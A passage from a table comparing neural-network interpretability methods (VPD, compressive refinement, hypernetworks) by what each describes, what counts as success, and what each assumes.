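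| VPD | The pieces of the weights that each input uses | Pieces that add up to the weights and withstand deletions of the rest | That a few simple pieces perform a simple computation |
| Compressive refinement | The description of the parts and their connections | Unchanged behaviour, and a code that matches what people understand | Explanatory optimism, and that anyone can design such a code |
| Hypernetworks | The information used to generate the weights | Accurate answers | That the method also works for large networks and harder tasks |
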